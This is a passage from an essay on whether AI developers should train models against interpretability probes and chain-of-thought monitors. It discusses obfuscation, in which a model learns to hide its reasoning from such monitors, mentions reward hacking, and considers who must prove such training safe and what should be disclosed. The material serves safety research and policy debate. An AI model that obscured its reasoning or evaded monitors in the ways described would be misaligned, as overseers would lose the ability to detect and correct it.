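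McGrath would not promise to refuse frontier companies as customers. He said Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring finished models, which he considers almost certainly harmless, or modest techniques, such as ones for reducing hallucinations. He said that a method that met his conditions, including a solution to the train/test problem, would be worthless unless someone used it when it mattered. He had not yet worked out how that would happen.

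His commercial argument gives good reasons to think Goodfire won't sell to frontier companies, but it doesn't show that those companies won't use the methods. If they can easily build the technology themselves, they don't need to buy it, and Goodfire has published enough about its probe rewards and its work on preference data for them to start. Their own incentives matter more. Baker and colleagues list several reasons why a company might put pressure on the chain of thought, including lower costs and the wish to show users presentable reasoning. Companies would be at least as tempted to use a probe that cheaply reduced hallucinations or reward hacking.

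### The burden of proof

Schoen's complaint that companies assume a method is safe until someone shows otherwise is based on how they have treated the chain of thought. He says that Anthropic originally trained on it, and that OpenAI had to produce a whole paper to show that this causes obfuscation. He adds that OpenAI still trains on it in deliberative alignment, without showing that this avoids the problem. In that method, a model learns from examples of reasoning about written safety rules. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that this is probably fine, because the reasoning and the answers in the examples both follow the rules, and because the judge in the later reinforcement learning stage did not see the reasoning, at least in the original version. The author admits that these arguments are vague.

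By Nanda's standard, critics must show that a method breaks something useful. He thinks this was easier for the chain of thought, because anyone can read it and its value is obvious, so activations would currently get less protection. One drawback is that a company might train against a tool for years before researchers find out how useful it could have been.

Outside researchers could run the tests for obfuscation that Nanda has in mind on a small open model. But they could not tell whether a particular frontier run had damaged a particular test, because that depends on the run's size, what the graders saw and how the model behaved during training.

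Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's disclosure shows how much this missing information matters. OpenAI's case looks very reasonable if readers assume that the missing facts support it, somewhat weaker if they rely only on the published evidence, and not convincing at all if they assume that OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade them. Redwood Research could reach a firm opinion only because OpenAI answered its questions and added information to the post.

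Researchers have started to work out what companies should publish about the chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) names five conditions that must hold for monitoring to work and proposes an indicator for each, but lets developers choose the best available measurement. In 2026, OpenAI released data and code for its monitorability tests so that other developers could report comparable results. It also added results for several of its older models to those models' system cards.

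A company that trained on internals could publish similar figures, such as the accuracy of held-out probes before and after each stage of training and the accuracy of new probes fitted afterwards. It would also need cases whose true labels didn't come from any of those probes. Critics can argue about which figures would be reassuring enough, but only the company that ran the training can produce them, so in practice it has to bear the burden of proof.
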